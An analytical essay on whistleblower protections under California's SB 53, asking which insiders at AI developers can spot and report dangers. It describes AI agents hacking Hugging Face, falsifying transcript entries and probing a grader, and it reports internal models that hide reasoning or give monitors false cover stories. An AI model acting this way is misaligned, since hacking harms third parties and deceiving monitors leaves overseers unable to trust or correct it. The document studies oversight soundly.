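Arnold and Llerena object to the definition because a company often cannot know whether an incident involved deception or a higher risk until someone has investigated it, and a report is meant to prompt that investigation. The break-in supports their objection, since it took outside researchers with access to the transcripts to document the tampering.

Hugging Face could in principle have told the state, because SB 53 also directs the Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from the public, as the law firm O'Melveny points out. But Hugging Face did not know until 20 July that a frontier developer's models were involved.

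### What METR and Redwood Research added

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

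The investigators also corrected the first explanation of the break-in, that the agents were stealing answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. They could already produce the right answers, but they expected the grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

Many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. Anyone who read those passages in early July could fairly easily have recognized what was happening. Finding the passages was harder, because the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI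 to do this.

OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding of falsified entries in the transcripts that OpenAI had handed over. Both can be true only if the graders and monitors read logs other than those transcripts.

### What the investigators could not ask

OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how extensive the security failure was and how well the company responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 extracts. The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

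Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when. OpenAI did not respond to Mission Local's request for comment. It had told METR that it chose the dates because agents first gained administrator rights on 26 June and made their last serious attack on Hugging Face on 13 July.

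METR defends the arrangement. It took no payment, and it says that OpenAI was very forthcoming and removed nothing important without a note in the text. METR wants other companies to invite investigators in early. To its credit, it admits that fear of discouraging those companies influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This shows how outsiders who need a company's permission can come to share some of an employee's caution.

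Mission Local emphasized that the agreed dates excluded the sighting in May, but the restriction on subject matter limited the investigation more. The alert of 27 June and the compromise found on 5 July both fall within the agreed period, yet the investigators could not examine why staff let the run continue or why their leaders had not heard of the message board. They also could not check OpenAI's technical report, which they did not see before publication. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. Still, almost all the evidence for the sequence of missed signals comes from OpenAI itself. The company's account is probably accurate, because it embarrasses OpenAI, but it may leave things out.

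California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making agents "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). If the case proceeds, the state could learn more by demanding internal messages from May and June and questioning the people who wrote them.

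## What are safety staff placed to see and report?

In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, most of OpenAI's alarms went to people who respond to security incidents. A specialist in model behaviour might have understood them better. LawAI makes a similar argument for SB 53's limit on who may report catastrophic risk. It argues that the people responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents are probably also best placed to judge a danger, so their reports should be better informed.

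### The case for relying on safety staff

Safety teams run dangerous-capability tests, which measure how well a model can do something harmful, such as planning how to make a toxin. Staff choose the tasks, switch off the filters that would make the model refuse, run the model many times and read the transcripts. They then write a summary for the managers who decide whether to release the model, and a shorter public report called a system card. Each version leaves out detail, so the people who ran the test know the most about it.

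Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes more than 20 percent of the tasks in such a test. A product manager who knows about the promise reads a score of 12 percent in the summary and concludes that the model is well under the limit. Only the engineer who ran the test can tell that the model is over it, because she knows that a faulty tool crashed half the runs, which counted as failures, and that the model completed 24 percent of the tasks in the runs that worked.

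*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes an information gap between the people who carry out a company's safety framework and almost everyone else, including senior managers, the board and employees on other projects. If even the board depends on the safety team's account, someone on that team may be the only person who can tell the attorney general that the account is wrong.

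Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them in autumn 2026, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people in such jobs "see risks before anyone else". Their careers give the claim some support. Tomek Korbak helped find out why overseers could learn less from the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models than from that of earlier models, a change that few other employees could have measured. Mikita Balesni was one of the first to notice that models could detect when they were being tested. But he noticed this at Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models, which suggests that his expertise mattered more than where he worked.

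### The letter of 2024

Safety staff were asking for legal protection before SB 53 existed. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The seven who gave their names had worked on safety, alignment, governance or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). The other six stayed anonymous, and four of them still worked at OpenAI.

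The letter's signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and independent experts, and allow open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish anyone who went public with confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, people who criticised the company had risked losing shares they had already earned, until Vox exposed the terms that May. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower law was too narrow, because it covers illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet regulated. SB 53's second tier addresses that complaint, but only for covered employees.

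The letter itself disclosed no hidden danger. But when it came out, one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told the *New York Times* that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the approval of a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this and then confirmed it. This is a good example of the kind of report the covered-employee idea is meant to produce, since Kokotajlo knew both what had happened and which step was missing. However, he went public only after leaving OpenAI, more than a year after the test.

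### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 is the best-known warning from an AI insider, but he did not work on safety. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), he described his job as research on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge body of text. Within five days his posts on X had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's earlier resignation statement. Leike had led safety work at OpenAI.

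Coxon wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. This was a judgement about a risk that both companies discuss openly. He told Mills (2026), who interviewed him for Axios in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He had been at Anthropic for four months, after working at OpenAI, and gave up Anthropic shares that would have vested two months later, which is good evidence that he meant his warning. He later stood by it in testimony, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

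Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The safety staff evidently knew at least as much as Coxon did, and Hubinger could voice his agreement without resigning. But Coxon's departure brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

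David Robinson, who left OpenAI in late September, fits the idea of a covered employee much better. Some news reports called him the head of OpenAI's safety systems team, but a company spokesperson described his work more modestly, as policy planning and safety transparency, including the development and release of system cards. He had also overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks. He was therefore probably among the people who best knew what the company had promised.

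Robinson's essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October argued that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough" and need the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that releasing models and fixing the problems that appear "guarantees periodic failures". His main example was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had announced in July. So he too was judging known events, though his judgement was well informed. OpenAI replied only that it keeps strengthening its safety and security.

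### Anonymous employees disclosed more

Anonymous sources came closer to revealing hidden facts. On 24 November, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen of them. They said that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their company's most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that these models were very hard to contain in internal tests. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

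The article does not give the sources' jobs, and some worked outside the two companies, so we cannot tell how many were safety staff. Much of what they said was opinion or close to what the companies' leaders had already said publicly. The most specific claim is that some internal models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the systems that monitor them. This could be a critical safety incident that the company had to report to the state, but Axios gives too little detail to judge. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

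A more useful warning came months before the Hugging Face break-in, when two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that relays this account from the *New York Times*. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor its August reply to an earlier congressional letter mentioned the warning, so the published record of missed signals was incomplete.

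The two employees' jobs are not public. Unlike the staff who misjudged the alerts of June and July, these two recognised a weakness and reported it to people who could fix it, but those people prioritised speed. Protection from retaliation would have mattered if either employee had then considered going to the attorney general.

People who give their names may share only opinions, because confidentiality agreements make facts much riskier to share. Some of the safety staff's successes are also missing from the public record. If a covered employee persuaded a manager to delay a release, or reported a danger to the attorney general in 2026, outsiders would probably not know yet.

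### The three dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

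OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken the trust that its work depends on. On 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not say what information was involved. A company can have fair reasons to withhold such details, since they might expose the information again. It also has to be able to dismiss people who are careless with secrets, whatever their job.

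The three replied on 8 October in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Each tells a different story:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR was his job. The letter says the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still working out its rules as it went along, and that he made every effort to follow them as they then stood.
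- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he discussed this with executives and board members, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang says the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

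They also deny leaking information about Astra's design to *The Information*, a news site that published an article about it on 1 September. They mention a rumour about a shared board memo and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

According to Constantin, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what someone shared, which gives OpenAI some reason for distrust. But they do not show that anyone shared a secret, and the three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

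The two accounts may differ less than they appear to. Balesni's explanation implies that some documents did go to outsiders, so the dispute could be about how much he needed to remove from them. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak describes rules that were still taking shape. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, wrote that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that whether a step as drastic as dismissing the three was justified depended crucially on what kind of information they had allegedly mishandled. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing this. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to dismiss them.

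### Would SB 53 have protected them?

All three were probably covered employees, even on a narrow reading of SB 53, but that may not help them much. METR and Redwood are not among the bodies to which the law lets covered employees report, so its special protection probably does not apply if OpenAI dismissed Korbak for how he spoke to METR.

Balesni spoke to executives, who may count as people with authority over him. He would still need to show that he was warning them of a specific and substantial danger, and that the warning contributed to his dismissal. Wang's account of her own dismissal does not include any warning by her. The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but did not say in their letter that the three had reported a hidden danger, or mention SB 53.

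The dismissals could discourage other safety staff from reporting even if OpenAI's account is correct. Colleagues know that three people who worked on safety abruptly lost their jobs, two of them after close contact with outsiders, but not which acts led to the dismissals. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though having just been dismissed, they are not well placed to judge this. Employees still talked to Axios in late November, but anonymously.

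### Few people, and easy to identify

Reliable current figures for the size of safety teams are hard to find. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told *Fortune* that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. There also seems to be no good survey of how willing AI staff are to report a danger. The closest evidence is a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 394 OpenAI employees signed, according to Korbak and colleagues. Hundreds of employees will evidently support a general view about how fast AI should develop, but that is much safer than disclosing a test result.

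Small numbers matter because one person is enough to bring a fact to light. If n people know it and each would report it with probability p, independently of the others, then:

P(at least one reports) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If six people each have a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one of them reports is 26 percent. With sixty people, it is 95 percent. If the six were specialists and three times as willing to report, at 15 percent each, the chance would still be 62 percent. Real colleagues do not decide independently, especially in a small team with one manager and similar views, so the true figures would be lower.

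Anonymity also offers less protection in a small group. If only six people saw a result, a company looking for the source of a leak has only six people to investigate, and it may ask to see their phones. The content of a report can identify its author, so SB 53's anonymous channel is least useful to people who know things few others know.

Staff also face financial and family pressure not to report. Employees at frontier developers receive part of their pay in shares, which lose value if a scandal damages the company. LawAI notes that SB 53's whistleblower protections do not extend to family members, although in the San Francisco Bay Area both spouses often work in the AI industry.

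Safety staff may also stay silent because they want to solve the problem. Korbak and colleagues say they had no reason to leak information about Astra, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is a respectable reason, and silence may often be the right choice. But it means the people who understand a danger best may prefer private negotiation, which can go on for a long time without the public learning anything.

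Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship among the obstacles to outside reviews of whether companies keep their safety commitments. Employees who expect managers to learn what they said may leave out the worst parts. But the paper also cites research showing that staff may tell reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior management. A reviewer who can interview safety staff in private might therefore learn things that staff would not report to any hotline.

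Reporting is even harder when the problem is in one's own work. Someone who discovers that a published safety report was misleading may have written it, and would then have to admit to a mistake or worse. (Nothing suggests that any of Robinson's reports was false.) Some of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample came forward despite this, but it gives safety staff a reason to stay silent that a colleague in another department would not have.

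Even if a covered employee accurately reports a danger, such as a reckless release, the state may have no clear power to stop it if it is lawful. LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

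## What do employees outside safety teams see?

Safety staff test a frontier model, but other people train it, guard the computers it runs on, set its launch date and describe it to the public. Some dangerous practices show up first in these other employees' work. No survey seems to have asked staff at frontier developers what dangerous practices they see, so the best guide is what each job involves.

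### What each job brings into view

Training researchers are the first to know when a training run changes. Suppose one of them notices that a colleague has removed the filter that kept virology papers out of the training data, because the model's biology scores were lagging, and that the scores then jumped. She may not know that the company's safety framework counts the filter as a safeguard, or that the safety team ran its biological weapons test on the older version of the model. To her, it looks like somebody fixed a data problem. Researchers who train agents also see them cheat on tasks that are too hard, possibly weeks before any formal test. But cheating is mostly a nuisance to someone trying to raise a model's score, who would naturally fix the task and restart the run.

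Infrastructure and security engineers control who can use which servers, so they see weak security, incidents and risky internal use firsthand. An access log might show an account copying hundreds of gigabytes at three in the morning from the server that holds a model's weights. An engineer can recognize that as alarming without knowing anything about AI. The danger is harder to recognize if the account belongs to one of the company's own agents, because an agent seeking extra permissions can look just like a carelessly configured script. An engineer who assumes it is a script error will remove the permissions and close the ticket without investigating what the model was trying to do. OpenAI's on-call responders may have made a similar mistake in June 2026.

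Product managers keep the launch schedule. If a launch is set for 3 March and the safety team's results are due on 10 March, the product manager knows that the company plans to release the model before anyone has read the results, and may know this before the safety team does. The product manager may not know whether the gap matters, since the team might already have tested a nearly identical model. Product managers also attend the meetings where executives weigh a known flaw against a delay, so if executives decide to release a model despite a known danger, product managers are likely to witness it. But they have a conflict of interest if the company judges them on launching on time.

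Policy and communications staff see drafts of the company's public statements. Suppose a draft announcement says that a new model gives no meaningful help with weapons, a safety engineer comments that the model gave meaningful help in two of nine tasks, and the sentence is published unchanged. The press officer handling the announcement can prove from the document's version history that the company knew, but she probably can't say whether this result makes the statement materially false.

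In-house lawyers may see the widest range of practices. They check public statements, advise on whether the company must report an incident to the state, and read the contracts in which the company promises customers that it will run tests. But they depend on engineers for the facts. If an engineer describes an agent's escape from a sandbox as a configuration error, a lawyer may conclude in good faith that there is nothing to report. Lawyers are also the least free to disclose what they learn. In California, they may reveal a client's confidences only in narrow circumstances, chiefly to prevent a crime likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and many dangerous AI decisions are not crimes.

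Finance staff exposed many of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied, and the wrongdoing in those cases was often in the accounts. An unsafe release may leave no trace in them. An accountant might still notice that the company set aside two weeks of computing for a test and used only three days, or that it cancelled an outside evaluation. Either is a reason to ask whether the test took place, although a shorter test could just be more efficient.

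Human resources staff know who is leaving and why. If four members of a six-person safety team resign within three months and all mention the same release in their exit interviews, human resources staff have strong evidence of a problem, but they may treat it as a morale issue. They also handle the papers that departing employees sign.

### Five years of exit papers at OpenAI

At OpenAI, those papers included the agreement that put departing employees' shares at risk until Vox exposed it in May 2024. It barred them for life from criticising the company, and even acknowledging the agreement breached it, according to a Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. The agreement made all six dangerous practices harder to report, though it was not one of them.

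Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told employees in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, according to a Vox account quoted by the blogger Hasnain. Somebody in human resources or the legal department must have handled these papers for five years. They probably saw them as ordinary contracts, and nothing in their jobs would have prompted them to ask what the contracts might keep the public from learning.

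Vox's second article relied on unnamed former employees and leaked documents, according to Business Insider. Some of these employees may have worked on safety, but anyone who left and read the agreement could see what it did, with or without safety expertise. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the provision, but Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that he and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. The documents established this in a way that testimony alone could not have, though a signature does not prove that Altman had read the terms. In a 2025 court filing reported by Fortune (2025), Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

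The disclosure quickly led OpenAI to drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and release former employees from it. The company also said it had never taken back anyone's shares and never would.

### A breach that the whole company heard about

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that no customer data had been stolen and that the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. The public learned of the breach in July 2024 from a *New York Times* article, which The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that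 others could, too* (2024). The article relied on two anonymous people and did not say what jobs they held.

A secret known to the whole company lasted 15 months, although any employee could have revealed it. The staff had all heard the same reassuring explanation from the same executives, and each could assume that a colleague who knew more about security would object if it were wrong. Having more people know a fact helps much less when they all learn it together and are given the same interpretation.

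Some employees worried that China or another foreign adversary could steal OpenAI's technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager whose work was to prevent serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that security was too weak. His job was close to that of safety staff, so his case is some evidence that specialists are better placed to recognise dangerous practices. He says OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024 for leaking other information, and calls the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI told the *Times* that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

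SB 53 probably would not require OpenAI to report an identical breach today, because the hacker took no model weights and nobody was hurt.

### Three people who gave their names

In November 2023 Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's Copilot Designer, an image generator based on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He found that it added harmful content to harmless requests. The prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised picture of a woman, as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024). Jones reported this to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and the executives in charge of the product, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Microsoft advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, which he did. In December he published an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which he says he deleted after Microsoft's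 lawyers demanded it.

He then approached Senate staff and Washington state's attorney general, and wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board on 6 March 2024. The commission confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its own reporting channels.

These harms are far from catastrophic, and Jones's main evidence came from a product that outsiders could also test. CNBC successfully repeated his tests. His position inside Microsoft helped because he knew that the company had received the warning. He could therefore complain, as a CNN report carried by WHDH describes, that it was marketing the tool as safe, including for children, despite known risks. An outsider could have found the flaw but could not easily have shown that managers knew about it.

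Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, had the same advantage on a larger scale. In 2021 she gave thousands of pages of internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. They included research by Facebook's own staff which found that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Haugen had not done that research, but she could read it because Facebook shared such studies widely on its internal network, and she could see that they conflicted with what executives told the public. Facebook accused her of taking the documents out of context. Her own team dealt with political misinformation, so she was closer to Facebook's equivalent of safety staff than her job title suggests. A disclosure like hers would be much harder at a frontier developer that limits each test result to the few people who need it, whether to hide something or to protect its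 secrets.

Few public cases from 2025 and 2026 involve a named employee outside a safety team reporting a specific problem, though private settlements and anonymous reports would not show up. In the clearest case, Devin Kim sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and its parent SpaceX in June 2026. *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Kim had worked on post-training, the stage in which a company shapes how a trained model behaves. He says he repeatedly warned managers that weak safeguards on the chatbot Grok could lead to discrimination and help people obtain weapons of mass destruction. By his account, his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safeguards and dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to the company's leaders.

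No court had tested these allegations when Kim filed them, and xAI had not responded. He now heads the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so he has a public position to defend as well as a claim for damages. His case does illustrate how the law shapes a warning. SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job. In his complaint, quoted in Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), he alleges that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". This wording is an odd way to describe a fear of mass-casualty weapons, but it fits a general whistleblower law that protects reports of lawbreaking.

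### Would more reporters mean more false alarms?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI told the San Francisco Public Press that if the law protected too many people, the number who might use it unfairly against companies would go "really high". People who don't understand AI might also send in honest but mistaken warnings. Nobody has published figures on the accuracy of reports at frontier developers, so the best evidence comes from internal hotlines in other industries.

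Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Welch (2020) puts the difference at 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and 20.4 percent less in settlements. The reports may not have caused the difference, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and stay out of court. But if most reports were noise that distracted managers from real problems, one would expect the opposite.

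More than half of the reports in that study concerned human resources matters such as harassment, which have little bearing on AI. NAVEX, which supplied those reports, breaks down accuracy by subject in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.37 million reports made in 2025 to 4,052 organisations. At the median organisation, investigators found 44 percent of reports to be at least partly correct. The table gives this share for selected subjects, pooled across all organisations.

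| Subject of report | Found at least partly correct |
|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 83% |
| Data privacy and protection | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 69% |
| Health and safety | 64% |
| Accounting, auditing and financial reporting | 46% |
| Harassment | 45% |
| Retaliation | 16% |

Companies confirm a larger share of reports about products and hazards than of reports about accounting, which is encouraging for a law that protects ordinary staff. NAVEX leaves out cases with too little information to decide, which raises the percentages somewhat. If a company receives 100 reports, confirms 35, rejects 45 and cannot settle the other 20, its rate is 44 percent, although it confirmed only 35 percent of all the reports. Another bias lowers the percentages, because the employer decides which reports are correct, and a company that wants to hide a practice will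 not confirm a report about it.

It is also easier to check whether a product is faulty than whether a model tends to deceive. The 69 percent figure is a fair guide to warnings that a test did not happen, but a poor guide to warnings that a model is dangerous.

Non-specialists will often learn of a danger secondhand, for example from a safety engineer at lunch. In the NAVEX data, managers were 47.7 percent more likely to confirm secondhand reports than firsthand ones, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (2019). If they confirmed 30 of every 100 firsthand reports, they would confirm about 44 of every 100 secondhand ones. Stubben and Welch suggest this is because people directly involved may keep quiet for fear of punishment, and because few people bother to file a petty complaint on someone else's behalf.

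Part of the gap may come from how managers judge reports, however. In experiments described in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024), managers found firsthand reports less credible because they suspected the employee of self-interest. A confirmed report is one that managers believed, and it may not be true. The gap is still a good reason not to dismiss a warning just because the person giving it did not run the test.

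### How a specialist can complete a report

A non-specialist's report can be useful even if the person is wrong about the danger. For example, an accountant might report that the company was billed for three days of computing for tests it had planned to run for two weeks. An investigator can then ask for the test logs, and a specialist who reads them may find that the model never attempted half the tasks. Without the report, the specialist might never have asked for the logs, which the accountant could not have interpreted. It helps if the accountant reports the dates and the invoice and leaves out any theory about what the model can do.

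The gain in accuracy can be large. Take the invented figures used earlier, in which 1 model in 50 is dangerous, a non-specialist flags 60 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safe ones, and a specialist flags 80 percent and 5 percent. Only about 6 percent of the non-specialist's alarms are correct. If a specialist independently examines each of those models and agrees with the alarm, then:

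P(dangerous | both raise the alarm) = (0.02 × 0.60 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.20 × 0.05) ≈ 49%

To check these warnings, the specialist would have to examine about a fifth of all models, and would wrongly clear one in five of the dangerous ones that the non-specialist had caught. A specialist's doubts are therefore a better reason to lower a warning's priority than to dismiss it. The check helps less if the specialist works for the same company and shares its assumptions, because the two judgements are then not independent.

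An internal audit team could bring the two people together. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that reports to the board, is independent of senior management and could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The team could take the accountant's invoice, demand the logs and find an engineer to read them. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers can capture internal audit, and that its value depends on whether its staff can recognise a practice that doesn't work. The team would need staff who understand AI, or the authority to borrow them from the safety team.

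The simplest route for an employee outside the safety team is to ask a colleague on it. If the practice breaks no law, SB 53 covers the safety engineer who reports the danger to the attorney general, but may not cover the product manager who first told her about it.

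## What do contractors and suppliers see?

A product manager at a frontier developer at least has the protection that California gives every employee. Many people who work on the same models don't, because they are self-employed or work for another company. Some rate a model's answers or try to make it misbehave. Others write code on six-month contracts or run the data centres where the models are trained.

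### How many contractors are there?

The best evidence for the common claim that AI companies have more contractors than employees is old and covers all of Google, not just its AI work. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that Google had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers and 102,000 employees. For Google's AI work alone, *The Nation* (2025) cites an estimate of up to 12,000 people at seven to ten contracting firms. The estimate comes from someone who had been working with the raters, and Google doesn't publish a number.

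The claim that contractors outnumber employees at frontier developers is plausible but unproven. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), but that count excludes contractors employed by other firms.

### Testers, evaluation firms and temporary engineers

Companies hire outside specialists, known as red-teamers, to look for ways to make a model do harm. Suppose a virologist spends two weeks in March questioning an unreleased model and gets it to give dangerous advice about a virus. She reports this and her contract ends. She doesn't know whether other testers found the same thing or whether anyone fixed it. In May the company releases the model, and she asks the same questions and gets the same answers. She now knows, as no ordinary user could, that the company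 had a warning two months before the launch. She still can't tell whether managers accepted the risk or tried a fix that failed.

A confidentiality clause would normally forbid the contractor to publish any of this. If she complains, the company can choose not to hire her again, so it doesn't need to dismiss her.

Evaluation firms under contract see more. They may run a series of tests, and those that work for several developers can compare one model with another. But the developer decides how long they have and how much of the model they can access. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report commissioned by Governor Newsom, calls for public disclosure of how much access evaluators had, whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to share what they found.

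One example is FrontierMath, a mathematics test that the research organisation Epoch AI used to assess OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI had paid for the test, and its contract barred Epoch from telling anyone, including the mathematicians writing the problems, until about the time OpenAI announced o3. This case involved nothing dangerous, but a similar clause could hide who paid for a test of a model's biological weapons skills.

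Like auditors, evaluation firms risk losing a client they expose. A large accounting firm has thousands of other clients, but an evaluation firm may have only four or five developers to sell to, and it could lose them all if it became known for going to the authorities.

Temporary engineers may see as much as employees do. LawAI notes that frontier companies commonly hire contractors for long engagements and important roles, including management. But if a temporary engineer complains and the company then doesn't renew their contract, they will find it hard to prove that the complaint was the reason.

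### Raters see many answers but little context

Labellers describe images, sound and text so that a model can learn from them. Raters score a model's answers. Both groups see what a model does in far more cases than any safety team could read, but each person sees only a small share of them.

Suppose a model gives a usable recipe in 1 of every 500 answers about poisons, and a rater checks 200 such answers a month. The chance that the rater sees at least one recipe is:

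1 − (499/500)^200 ≈ 33%

If 300 raters do this work, they will find about 120 recipes between them in a month. Most raters will see none, and the rest will probably assume the one they saw was a stray error. An individual rater can report only one bad answer, while the developer, which collects all the ratings, can see the pattern.

Raters may also lack the time or knowledge to judge what they see. Google asked contractors in 2023 to rate its Bard chatbot's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. Under its guidelines, raters did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check" for some answers. A rater without medical training could not have known whether the dose was right. But anyone who read the guidelines could see that the check was weak, which is useful evidence about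 how a company tests its product.

### What Grok's trainers saw

xAI provides the clearest recent case of such workers seeing a danger early. In September 2025 Business Insider reported that some people training its chatbot Grok had come across AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire* (2025), more than 30 current and former employees spoke to the reporters, and twelve described large amounts of explicit content, including users' requests for AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

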